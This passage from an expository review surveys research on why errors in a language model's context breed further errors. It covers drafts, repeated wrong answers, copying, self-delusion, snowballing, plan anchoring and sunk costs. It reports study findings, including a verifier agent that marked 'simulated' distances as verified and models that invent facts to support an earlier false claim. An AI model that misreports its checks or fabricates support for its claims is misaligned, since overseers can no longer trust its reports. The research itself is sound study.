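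Both at least double the compute needed to answer. Rewriting a draft is partly a new attempt at the problem, so some of the benefit may come from the extra work. The experiments do not separate this from the effect of a cleaner context.

The second remedy is to train the model to start again. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones. In the examples with correct drafts, the model checks the draft and reuses its answer. In the others, it checks the draft and judges it "incorrect", and this is followed by reasoning that the model had produced when it solved the problem without a draft.

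With one wrong draft, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 17.5% to 40.6%. On the other three contest sets, it rose by only 2 to 7 points and stayed far below the score without a draft. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems, with a reward for correct final answers, raised accuracy by 2 to 5 points.

When the draft was correct, the training lowered accuracy by 22 to 28 points on the four sets, from at least 70% to between 45% and 51%. The original model scored about the same with no draft, so the trained model gained little from seeing a correct answer. The paper describes the method as a proof of concept for this reason.

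### Repeating a wrong answer

A conversation in which the same wrong answer recurs several times is a more serious case than a single failed draft. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) studies such conversations. Its title term covers several ways a context narrows a model's answers, including the repetition of mistakes. In one condition, the user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer. In the other, the conversation shows the assistant giving the same wrong answer one or more times, and the user repeats the question without objecting.

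The headline result is a drop of 38% in mathematics, relative to starting accuracy, and 40% in coding for three proprietary models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 43 problems about geometric shapes, each answered 50 times, GPT-4.1 fell from 45.6% to 16.6% after two wrong answers by the assistant, Gemini from 64.9% to 38.1%, and Sonnet only from 84.6% to 79.3%. The average loss was 37% of starting accuracy, or about 20 percentage points. When the user suggested the wrong answer, it was 39%, or about 22 points.

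For coding, the average loss was 36% after five wrong solutions from the assistant and 45% after a wrong suggestion from the user. These averages are presumably relative too, but the paper does not give the scores behind them. The test gave each model 50 problems that it had failed on its first try. Because these problems were mostly hard and were selected separately for each model, the figures do not describe coding problems in general or allow comparisons between models.

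Nam and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by giving three small open models one to five wrong answers before asking again. The table shows accuracy averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | No mistake | One mistake | Five mistakes | Relative loss after one and after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.0 | 48.1 | 37.8 | 17%, 35% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.2 | 24.2 | 15.7 | 41%, 62% |
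| Qwen3-4B | 65.1 | 58.8 | 49.3 | 10%, 24% |

The abstract reports a further drop of "14+%" as repeated mistakes rise from one to five. This figure refers to the relative loss, which grew from 10% to 24% for Qwen3-4B and by more for the other two models. Accuracy fell by a further 8 to 10 points for each model.

The drops differ widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. Qwen3-4B's score barely changed on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning (65.7% with no mistake, 63.6% after five), but fell from 40.9% to 15.2% on GPQA-Diamond. On a test of characters' motives, Gemma-2-2B's score fell from 38.1% to 0.3% after one mistake. A problem on that test counts as wrong if any part of it is wrong, which magnifies any loss.

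These benchmarks avoid the selection problem because they were not limited to questions that the models sometimes failed. The wrong answers were chosen at random from the incorrect options. They are less realistic than Cheng and colleagues' drafts, but they make it easier to tell whether the context caused a repeated error. If the context instead contained errors that the model often makes, the model might have made the same error anyway.

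The models repeated even a random error in their context. On GPQA-Diamond, a model with no preference among the three wrong options would pick the one in the context in about a third of its wrong answers. Across seven open models, the share was between 45% and 87% after two repetitions and between 75% and 99% after ten. A longer context alone should not favour one wrong option over the others, so this is good evidence that the content of the history causes the repetition.

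It is harder to say how much of the accuracy loss this explains. More repetitions also make the conversation longer, and the experiments did not test equally long histories with neutral content. In the geometry test, the assistant's earlier replies gave an answer without any working. A model might copy that format and answer without reasoning, which would lower its score even if the number itself had no influence. Copying the format cannot explain all of the loss, however, because the average loss was similar after a user's suggestion, which sets no such example.

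Correct answers earlier in the context can also make a model's output less varied. Nam and colleagues showed models an unusual but working solution to each of five coding problems, repeated over five turns. On three of the problems, Sonnet then gave the same solution all 50 times, though its code had varied before. Following a worked solution is often useful, and the models appear to do it whether or not the solution is right.

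The results are less clear for mistakes that the models made themselves. In the same paper, models attempted a question up to three times with their earlier answers in the context, mainly to test a method of training on artificial errors. Before that training, Qwen2.5-3B scored 28.8% on GPQA-Diamond with one attempt and 36.9% with three. This gain may not mean that seeing earlier answers helped, because the paper does not specify whether a problem counts as solved when any of the attempts succeeds. If it does, the score cannot fall with more attempts, even if each wrong answer makes the next one worse.

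## Why errors in the context produce more errors

The experiments so far show that wrong answers in a context can cause further wrong answers, but they don't show why. Researchers have proposed at least five explanations, more than one of which could be true. The explanations differ mainly in the kind of new error they predict.

| Explanation | What happens | New errors it predicts |
|---|---|---|
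| Continuing in character | The model writes what the apparent author of the history would write next | More errors of any kind |
| Exposure bias | Training gave the model little practice after its own mistakes | Errors after any unfamiliar history, with no particular resemblance to the old ones |
| Copying | The model reproduces text from its context | The same wrong text again |
| Self-delusion | The model treats its own guess as evidence about the world | Later steps that fit the guess |
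| Consistency | The model supports a claim it has already made | New false statements that back up the old one |

Models can make errors on long tasks even when they have made none before. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, attribute mistakes on long, repetitive tasks to small errors in the attention mechanism, the part of a model that draws information from earlier tokens. These add up, and the answer is wrong once their total crosses a threshold. The paper's two-parameter formula for accuracy fitted results from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks, with some deviations. The accumulation of small errors could explain why accuracy falls as a task gets longer, but not why a history containing errors lowers accuracy more than a correct one of the same length.

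### Continuing in character

Much of a language model's training consists of predicting the next token of existing text. A text full of mistakes usually comes from someone who makes many mistakes, so a good predictor should expect more of them. Sinha and colleagues offer this hypothesis to explain self-conditioning. They compare self-conditioning with in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. In both cases the model continues a pattern, but in self-conditioning the pattern includes the model's own errors.

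A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the idea. Suppose a text comes from one of two writers. The careful one gets 1% of answers wrong and the careless one 50%, and the odds are 99 to 1 at the start that the writer is careful. Each wrong answer multiplies the odds of the careless writer by 50 (0.50 / 0.01), while each right answer roughly halves them (0.50 / 0.99). After k errors in 10 answers, the odds of the careless writer are

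(1/99) × 50^k × (0.50/0.99)^(10−k).

| Errors in 10 answers | Probability that the writer is careless | Predicted chance that the next answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 91% | 46% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 50% |

The last column averages the two writers' error rates. With two errors, it is 0.903 × 1% + 0.097 × 50%, or about 5.7%.

Predicting this way is sound when someone else writes the text, but an agent uses the prediction to write its own next answer. After two errors in ten answers, the eleventh will probably be right, and the predicted error rate then falls to 3.5%. If the eleventh is wrong, the rate rises to 42%. It takes about six right answers to offset one wrong one.

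A whole range of writers would fit the running-sum results better than just two. With two writers and a long history, the calculation switches from the careful writer to the careless one at about 15% errors, and a higher share makes almost no further difference. But Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy kept falling as they raised the share.

Results at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, are also hard to explain this way. The careless writer's mistakes would be spread over many wrong totals, so the right total would still be the most likely single answer. A model that could work out the sum would therefore get it right, however careless the history looked. Yet accuracy in ordinary runs fell at temperature 0 too. Either something else caused that decline, or a faulty history also interferes with the arithmetic.

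The evidence is clearer that models continue the format of their history. Sinha and colleagues told models to reason step by step but left the reasoning out of the earlier turns. After a few turns, the models stopped reasoning. This shows that a pattern in the history can override an explicit instruction, but it doesn't show that models also match the accuracy of their history.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that contextual drag has a related cause. In their account, models learn from structured, high-quality text, where relying on earlier text usually helps, and then rely just as heavily on a coherent draft that is wrong. This would also explain why correct drafts help so much. One could test the idea directly by varying the training data and checking whether the effect changes. Cheng and colleagues leave that to future work, so the link to next-token training is still a conjecture.

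Some results on multiple-choice questions do not seem to fit the explanation that the model is continuing in character as a careless writer, whose answers should vary more. Nam and colleagues had seven open models answer 50 questions from GPQA-Diamond 50 times each and measured the entropy of their answers, which is 0 if a model always picks the same option and 2 if it picks all four equally often. All seven models' answers varied less after ten repetitions of one answer in the context. For Qwen3-4B, entropy fell from 0.78 to 0.15 after two repetitions and to 0.02 after ten. The model could still be continuing in character as someone who never changes their mind, but an explanation that allows both more and less variety predicts very little.

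### Too little practice after mistakes

During next-token training, a model reads tokens from existing text. In use, it also reads tokens it has written itself, including its mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Sinha and colleagues credit Ranzato and colleagues (2015) with proposing reinforcement learning as a remedy, because it trains a model on its own outputs and so teaches it to correct its mistakes.

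A model that continues in character makes more errors because it has learned that errors follow errors. Exposure bias is a different explanation, in which the model has learned too little about what should follow an error. This can't apply to every kind of mistake, because text on the web contains plenty of errors and corrections. It is more plausible for mistakes that models make often but people rarely make.

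The same problem occurs in imitation learning, where a program learns to act from recordings of an expert. A program that has only seen a driver stay in lane has no examples of how to get back into it. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the cost of this can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the program has a chance ε of making an error at each step while it is on the expert's path, and that in the worst case it gets every step wrong after its first error. In a task of T steps, an error at step 1 then costs T steps, an error at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

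ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1) / 2.

With ε = 1%, the worst case is 0.55 wrong steps in a 10-step task and 2.1 in a 20-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps. With a constant error rate, the number would only double, from 0.1 to 0.2.

The worst case assumes that the program never recovers. If every error causes at most three wrong steps, the expected number of wrong steps is at most 3εT, which grows only in proportion to length. The number can also grow with the square of the length even if the chance of a new error stays the same. In Serval's counter experiment, a single wrong count made the later counts wrong even though the model went on adding 1 correctly.

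If past errors do raise the chance of new ones, the error rate itself can compound. An appendix to *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches this with the approximation

q_t ≈ q + c × (q_1 + … + q_{t−1}),

where q_t is the chance of an error at step t, q is the chance after an error-free history, and c is the effect of earlier errors. This gives q_t ≈ q × (1 + c)^(t−1). With q = 1% and c = 0.05, the error rate is about 2.5% at step 20 and 11% at step 50. The formula describes how errors could build up, whatever the cause. Its authors do not fit it to data, and they note that it only works while the predicted probabilities stay below 1.

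To test whether lack of practice is the problem, Nam and colleagues trained small models on multiple-choice questions with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. They added wrong answers to the context in only one of two versions of the training. They then tested the models on conversations in which the assistant had already given three wrong answers. The table shows the accuracy of Gemma-2-2B on ARC, a set of school science questions used in training, and on GPQA-Diamond, which was not used in training.

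| Test | Before training | Ordinary training | Training with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 55.4 | 70.9 | 88.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.5 | 4.0 | 33.8 |

Random guessing would score 25% on GPQA-Diamond, so a score of 3.5% suggests that the model kept choosing the wrong option from its context. Training with wrong answers largely stopped this. The benefit was less consistent for Qwen3-4B. On science and knowledge tests, its average score was about the same as after ordinary training (58.4% against 58.6%), but on social reasoning tests it was much higher (65.2% against 47.3%).

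These results fit exposure bias, but the models may simply have learned to disregard earlier answers. Nam and colleagues also found that the gains did not necessarily carry over to repeated attempts in which the context contained the model's own earlier answers. Training a model to ignore planted mistakes therefore does not necessarily teach it to repair its own.

### Copying from the context

Language models contain attention heads, small units that pick out earlier tokens and pass information from them forward. Some of these, called induction heads, copy by finding an earlier place where the current text occurred and making whatever followed it there more likely. Olsson and colleagues described them in 2022. If the context contains a failed tool call and the model starts to write a call that begins the same way, these heads make the same ending more likely.

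Copying can also make further copying more likely. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) cites Xu and colleagues' (2022) finding that the more often a sentence appears in the context, the more likely a model is to write it again. He then asks what happens when the context also contains an error message, which ought to discourage repetition.

Gumaan tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars. He measured the probability that a model would write a particular failing call in three contexts:

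1. before the call had been made;
2. after the call and a neutral acknowledgement that did not say whether it had worked;
3. after the call and its error message.

The change from the first context to the second shows the effect of having the call in the context, and the change from the second to the third shows the effect of learning that the call failed.

For every model, the failed call was more likely after the failure than before it. On average, the probability of each token in the call rose by a factor of about 2.8. Among four candidate calls for the same step, the failed one rose in probability from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always chose the most likely token, they produced exactly the same call in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it. The rate after the failure ranged from 43% for the smallest model to zero for two of the others.

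About 83% of the increase in the failed call's likelihood came from having the call in the context. The error message made the call slightly more likely still, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again. The correct call also became more likely in the office test because it shares most of its text with the failed one, but its increase was much smaller. In a second test, on repairing short Python programs, the error message made three of the models less likely to repeat the faulty code, but this effect was far too weak to cancel the effect of having the code in the context.

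Shortening the error message made little difference, but replacing the failed call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the increase. These models therefore repeated failed calls mainly because the text of the call was in their context, regardless of how they interpreted the error message.

This does not establish that induction heads are responsible, because Gumaan measured outputs and did not intervene inside the models. A model that continues in character would also be more likely to repeat a call in its history, and a neutral acknowledgement would not signal that it should stop. The models are tiny by current standards, and the larger model in each family showed a weaker effect.

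Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, intervened inside models, though on a simpler mistake. After "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave the bag to", the natural next word is "Anna". For a period early in training, the small Pythia language models give the repeated name, "Ben", a higher probability. Dahiya and Blondin identified attention heads that write the repeated name and replaced their output with its average on texts without a repeated name. This shifted predictions towards the right answer in models of 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Copying heads can therefore cause wrong answers, but the result concerns one word in partly trained models. Nobody in the work discussed here has run the equivalent experiment on a history of failed actions.

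*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model can choose the wrong value from its context even when its internal state contains the right one. The paper examined cases where this wrong choice occurred, often because the model favoured recent text. In Qwen2.5-3B, a simple classifier could recover the correct value from the model's internal state 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. It is not yet known whether past errors misdirect models in the same way.

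Exact copying cannot explain all of these errors. In the Game of 24, new answers resembled the wrong draft but were not identical to it. The running-sum task calls for a new total at nearly every turn, so a model that only copied would tend to repeat earlier totals. Counting how many wrong answers match an earlier total would show how much copying contributes to the errors in that task.

### Taking a guess as evidence

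A prediction model can also be misled by its own choices. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021) and explain it with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew. In every record, the opened box contains the prize.

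Now the model has to choose a box itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks box 1 or box 2 with equal probability. Suppose it picks box 1. In the records, opening box 1 always meant that the prize was in box 1, so the model now predicts a prize with certainty. The correct probability is still one half, because the model's choice was a guess. In symbols, with θ for the box that contains the prize and a for the choice,

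P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1, but P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = 1/2.

The "do" marks the action as one the model itself took, so the action is not evidence of where the prize was beforehand. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a system should learn from the results of its actions and never from the fact that it chose them. Their example also shows how self-delusion can lead to exposure bias. If the box contains the frog, the model is in a situation that never occurs in its records.

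The same reasoning applies to the shop in Berlin, again with invented numbers. Suppose Berlin time and UTC are equally likely at first, and people who write "the times are Berlin times" in a plan are right 95% of the time. Suppose also that a failed test is ten times as likely if the times are in UTC. After the test fails, an agent that knows its plan was a guess should favour UTC by 10 to 1. An agent that treats the plan as if it were written by someone who had checked starts at 19 to 1 for Berlin time, and still favours it by 1.9 to 1 after the failure.

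This may explain plan anchoring, but it has limits. A conclusive observation would correct the false belief in either agent. When the model can see everything the expert knew, both ways of treating an action give the same prediction. In the running sum, the only thing the model can't see is which kind of writer produced the answers. In the illustration with two writers, a model that treats its own slips as evidence of a careless writer makes the mistake that Ortega and colleagues describe.

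Their argument is mathematical and shows how an ideal predictor would go wrong. It does not show that self-delusion causes the failures of current agents. They also found that suitable training can teach a system to treat its actions correctly. Self-delusion therefore remains a conjectural explanation of why agents keep to bad plans.

### Supporting an earlier claim

A model may also make new false statements to support one it has already made. Zhang and colleagues (2023) call this snowballing in their study of hallucinations, which are false statements that models present as fact. For example, a model might answer at once that a number is not prime and then invent factors to justify the answer. Copying alone does not explain the invented factors, because they did not appear earlier in the context.

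In more recent examples, models repeat false claims from earlier turns but elaborate on them little. In one conversation from *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), a model wrongly listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* among novels with child narrators, then repeated the list in an abstract it wrote in the next turn. When its earlier replies were left out of the context, it wrote an abstract without the wrong examples. In another conversation, GPT-5.2 credited a paper to the researchers who wrote a related one that it had probably used earlier. These are single cases, and copying would explain them just as well as a tendency towards consistency would.

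Questions of opinion are useful here because they have no wrong answers that could be blamed on carelessness. Nam and colleagues asked three proprietary models to answer yes or no to 56 controversial claims, 50 times each. Fewer than 5% of responses differed from the model's usual answer to the claim. That share rose to 18% when the context presented the opposite answer as the user's view, and to 28% when it presented that answer as the assistant's own earlier reply. The models therefore gave more weight to a position attributed to themselves than to one attributed to the user, even though they had not taken it.

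### Whether the errors must be the model's own

Errors in the context can do harm even when the model did not make them. Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the history, Cheng and colleagues often used other models' drafts, and Gumaan used fixed rules, such as leaving out a required argument, to create failing calls.

A standard language model also has no separate record of which tokens it wrote. If the context is identical, including the speaker labels, its predictions are the same whether the model or an experimenter wrote the text. Authorship can affect predictions only through differences in the text, such as the model's own style and the mistakes it is likely to make.

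Labelling an error as the model's own or as someone else's can affect whether the model repeats it, but the direction of the effect varies. Nam and colleagues tested models on GPQA-Diamond with a wrong option already in the context. When the assistant had given that option twice, 87% of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers repeated it, compared with 47% when the user had suggested it once. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 58% and 89%. These figures do not isolate the label's effect, because the number of repetitions and the wording also differed. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) kept the false claim identical and found that models corrected it more often when it was labelled as coming from a user, a tool or memory than when it was labelled as their own thought.

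*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) compared how models from four families responded to corrections when they had written the draft and when they had not. A checker had confirmed that the corrections were good. Models that had written the drafts rejected 15.3% of the corrections, compared with 20.4% for models new to the drafts. The 95% confidence interval for this 5.1-point difference runs from 12.9 points fewer rejections by the models that wrote the drafts to 2.7 points more, so the difference may be due to chance. In 38 of the 39 cases where a model rejected a correction to its own draft, it objected that the correction was inadequate or broke something else. The study found no sign that these models favored their own work. But accepting a correction is easier than finding one, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a model's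 own errors lead it to make more.

Nam and colleagues expect a model's own errors to do more harm than random ones, because the model is already likely to make them. This also makes the effect hard to measure, since the model might have made them anyway. Gumaan avoided using models' own mistakes partly because each model would then have faced different problems, with larger models making rarer and harder mistakes. A fairer test would use the same question and label throughout, and compare an error the model often makes with an equally plausible one it rarely makes. It would also need to measure how often the model makes each error when neither is in its context.

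## Keeping to the initial plan after contrary observations

In the shop example, the failed test at turn 4 gives the agent enough information to drop its assumption that the order times are Berlin times. To use that information, the agent has to do four things, and it can fail at any of them:

1. Notice the observation. If the failure is one line in a log of 200 passing tests, it may have no effect on what the model writes next.
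2. See that the observation conflicts with the plan. The agent may treat a failed test as normal for a half-finished rewrite.
3. Trace the conflict to the right assumption. The agent may blame its comparison at midnight and never question the time zone.
4. Change the plan and the next action. The agent may write that the times must be in UTC, then carry out the next item of its old plan anyway.

All four failures can lead the agent to edit the grouping function again at turn 5, but they need different remedies.

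| What went wrong | What might help at turn 5 |
|---|---|
| The agent missed the failed test | Show the failed test on its own |
| It saw no conflict with the plan | Have it compare the result with what the plan predicted |
| It blamed the wrong assumption | Tell it that the times are in UTC |
| It did not change the plan | Require a new plan before the next edit |

Highlighting the failed test would not help an agent that has already read it and attributed the failure to the comparison at midnight. The agent's written reasoning may show which step failed, but an agent can read a result without mentioning it.

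*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that fail to notice that their environment isn't as they assume. In one case, a shell command fails for lack of permission, and the agent issues further commands that depend on the change the first was meant to make. In another, someone renames the columns of a database, and the agent keeps writing queries for the old names. It could have discovered the new names by checking the database again, but it didn't.

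Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 41 of these, an agent had the evidence in its input but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent assigned to verify results noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms in question as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 runs.

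Agents responded to a problem in 34 of the 95 runs, usually by replanning or retrying, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so it repeated the same loop in a different form. In terms of the four operations, these agents saw that something was wrong but did not trace it to the right assumption.

These numbers do not show how often agents ignore contrary evidence, because the sample contains only failures and so excludes agents that used the evidence and succeeded. A language model, Claude, made the judgements about evidence, and the paper does not compare them with human judgements.

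### Answering before all the facts are in

An agent often has to start work on incomplete information, as when the shop owner's request leaves out the time zone. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. One school mathematics problem became five messages, in substance:

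1. How long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. He is preparing for a fight with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs per hour.
4. He wants 60 in total.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

After the fourth message, a model might answer that Jay needs three hours. The fifth message makes this wrong because eight snowballs melt per hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours.

Laban and colleagues ran 600 instructions on 15 models, ten times each per setting, covering six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. Every model did worse on every task when it received the instruction in pieces across several messages, and scores were on average 39% lower than with the complete instruction. When the models got all the pieces in one message, they scored 95% as high as with the complete instruction, so splitting it lost little information. The scoring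 also favored the split version, because a model could try several times and the conversation ended as soon as it gave a correct answer.

The paper divides the loss into lower aptitude and higher unreliability. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's scores over ten runs of the same instruction, which is close to its best result. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points.

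This division can mislead on tasks where answers are only right or wrong. A model that solves a problem in all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it solves the problem in only six, its aptitude is still 100 but its unreliability rises to 100. The result therefore shows that models can often still find the right answer, but not why they fail in the other runs.

Laban and colleagues suspect that premature answers hurt performance, because an early solution contains guesses about missing details and the model goes on relying on them after the user's later messages contradict them. In the programming and mathematics tasks, conversations in which the model first proposed a solution during the first fifth of the turns scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Correct programs written over several turns also had 27% more characters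 than those written from the complete instruction, possibly because the models patched their first attempts instead of starting again.

This is consistent with plan anchoring, but the models chose when to answer, and some problems may both invite a quick guess and be harder to solve. To test whether early answers cause the harm, an experimenter would have to run the same problems with early answers forced in some runs and forbidden in others.

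Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the cause is a gap between what the user means and what the model takes the user to mean, not a lack of ability. The two accounts are compatible, because a wrong guess about the user's intent does lasting harm only if the model keeps it after the user has supplied the missing details.

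### The same facts with and without earlier answers

The cleanest test of plan anchoring would give two copies of a model the same facts but include the model's own earlier plan in only one copy's context. Laban and colleagues came close to this with two models on four of the tasks, when they added a last message that repeated all the pieces of information given earlier.

| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
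|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then all pieces again | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The last message contains the same facts in the second and fourth rows. The only difference is that in the fourth row it follows a conversation that includes the model's earlier answers. There, GPT-4o scored 14 points lower and GPT-4o-mini 18. Any misunderstanding about what the user wants should have cleared up by the last message. But the conversation also makes the context longer, so the earlier answers may not account for the whole drop.

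In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models on the split instructions. All five, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, still did worse than with the complete instruction. To remove the earlier answers, the researchers then replayed each conversation with the same user messages but replaced all of the model's replies before the last one with "Acknowledged." The model wrote a new final answer from this edited conversation.

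The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shorter context does not explain the gain. In a subset of 264 conversations, the score rose by 0.069 with the short neutral text and by 0.068 when that text was repeated to match the length of the original replies.

Splitting the instruction lowered scores by an average of about 0.19 across the five models, and blanking the model's earlier replies recovered only about a seventh of that loss. Blanking removes useful work along with wrong assumptions. It raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to software tools but lowered them by 0.133 on programming, where an earlier draft is probably useful. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall without its replies.

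Among conversations with a right or wrong outcome, blanking turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because models can give different answers to the same input even at temperature 0. When Li and colleagues reran 60 of their strongest single-reply replacements two more times, the effect went in the same direction all three times in only 43 cases.

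In 237 conversations where splitting the instruction had hurt the result, they blanked one reply at a time and let the model continue from there. Blanking at least one reply improved the result in 64% of the conversations, though some improvements would occur by luck with about six replies to try in each. On average, 58% of the replacements made no difference and 11% made the result worse. A minority of replies therefore seem to do most of the harm, but the experiment does not show whether those replies contained a plan or a false assumption.

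### Where contrary evidence gets lost

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tracked what agents did with evidence against a stated hypothesis. They built small collections of documents about fictional people and events so that a model could not answer from memory. An agent had eight actions in total, which it could use to search a collection or open documents. In one version, the user only asked a question, such as who wrote a book. In the other, the user also gave a wrong guess and asked the agent to check it.

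The table shows how the wrong guess changed the results of four of the models, in percentage points. "Found" means that at least one document against the guess appeared in the search results, and "opened" means that the agent opened at least one such document.

| Model | Correct answers | Contrary document found | Contrary document opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | −55.5 | −55.0 |
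| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | −9.5 | −32.5 |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +0.5 |

GPT-5.6 Luna often did not find the contrary evidence. Qwen3-Next usually found it but left it unopened more often than before. GLM-5 opened it about as often as before but gave more wrong answers. The changes for Claude Opus 5 were too small to distinguish from chance.

The search tool may have contributed to Luna's problem. The model tended to include the guessed name in its queries, and the tool matched documents by their words, so it returned documents that mentioned that name. The experiment cannot distinguish a preference for evidence that supports the guess from a poor choice of search terms.

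An instruction to look for evidence against the leading hypothesis raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30.1 points while hardly changing how often the model opened contrary documents. Under the same instruction, MiniMax M2.5 opened them 7 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. An agent that reads contrary evidence does not necessarily use it. Xiao and Yu describe these tests of instructions as exploratory.

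The models may have given the guess more weight than their sources because it came from the user. In another version, which is closer to plan anchoring, the models had to state their own hypothesis before searching, and the effects were smaller and less consistent. But these hypotheses were blind guesses about a fictional person, and an agent may stick more firmly to a plan that it had reasons for and has begun to carry out.

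### Work already done

The sunk-cost fallacy is continuing with something because of the money or effort already put into it, even though no later choice can recover them. An agent that has worked on a bad plan for 40 turns might keep to it for this reason, or simply because its context is full of text about that plan.

Xiao and Yu tested both possibilities. Each question had a productive route to the answer and a dead end. For example, to find the organisation founded by the curator of a fictional event, the agent had to investigate the curator's delegation, while the event's organising committee was a dead end. Xiao and Yu gave each agent a history of ten searches, either along the dead end or on unrelated matters, and kept the two kinds of history nearly equal in length. The agent then had 12 actions left. They counted it as having switched if at least one of its own searches returned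 mostly documents from the productive route.

Eight of the nine models tested switched less often after the dead-end history. Qwen3-Next switched in 100% of runs with no history, 87% after unrelated searches and 23.5% after the dead end, so the length of the history explains only a small part of the drop. The drop was much smaller in the other seven of these eight models, between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points, and they still switched in more than 80% of runs.

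The authors then described the same dead-end work either as the agent's own or as notes from a previous assistant. They found no clear difference in how often any model switched. Qwen3-Next switched somewhat less often when the work was described as someone else's, though this could be chance. The sunk-cost effect in humans usually depends on who made the investment, so these agents were probably responding to the content of the history rather than to the loss of their own effort.

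Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, found something similar with a business decision. OpenAI's o4-mini had to divide $20 million between two divisions of a company, one of which had done badly after an earlier investment. It gave that division $4.65 million on average when the model itself had made the first investment, and $5.18 million when a predecessor had. People in the original experiment did the opposite, spending the most on a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

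Two other versions produced much more commitment to the failing division. In one, two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals and kept backing the division in 99.2% of cases, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other only advised. In the other, the prompt told a single model to act as an executive who had championed the division for over 20 years, held stock options tied to it and feared for his job. The model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget, but it may have been playing its role well, since such an executive has selfish reasons to protect the division. None of these versions included a long run of actions and observations, so they are better evidence of how a prompt's framing affects a decision than of how an agent handles its own history.

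### A false goal in Pokémon

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model family, describes a much longer run in which an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue, a game that takes many thousands of actions to finish. The harness kept a list of goals in the context and replaced the record of actions with a summary every 100 turns. Every 25 turns, another copy of Gemini read the same context and pointed out mistakes.

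In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, he wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in the original. The agent set out to find the Tea several times and spent many hours on it, keeping the goal even after failing to find the item.

The report calls it "context poisoning" when false information about the game gets into many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summaries. Undoing this could take a very long time, and meanwhile the agent pursued impossible or irrelevant goals. In one case, it planned to enter and leave a house in the hope that a guard would have moved. Summarising the history did not solve the problem, because a false goal could survive in the summary. The copy of Gemini that reviewed the agent's play sometimes added to these fixations, perhaps because it read the same false information.

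The report also notes that when the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. It calls this anecdotal. Nobody held context length fixed while changing the content, so long-context degradation could also explain the repetition.

The idea about the Tea came from what the model had learned about the remakes in training, not from the agent's history, so the model could have had it again with an empty context. In a second run, the developer told the model to play as if it had never seen the game, and it avoided several such mistakes. This suggests that training knowledge was part of the problem, but it doesn't show how much the repeated goals in the context contributed.

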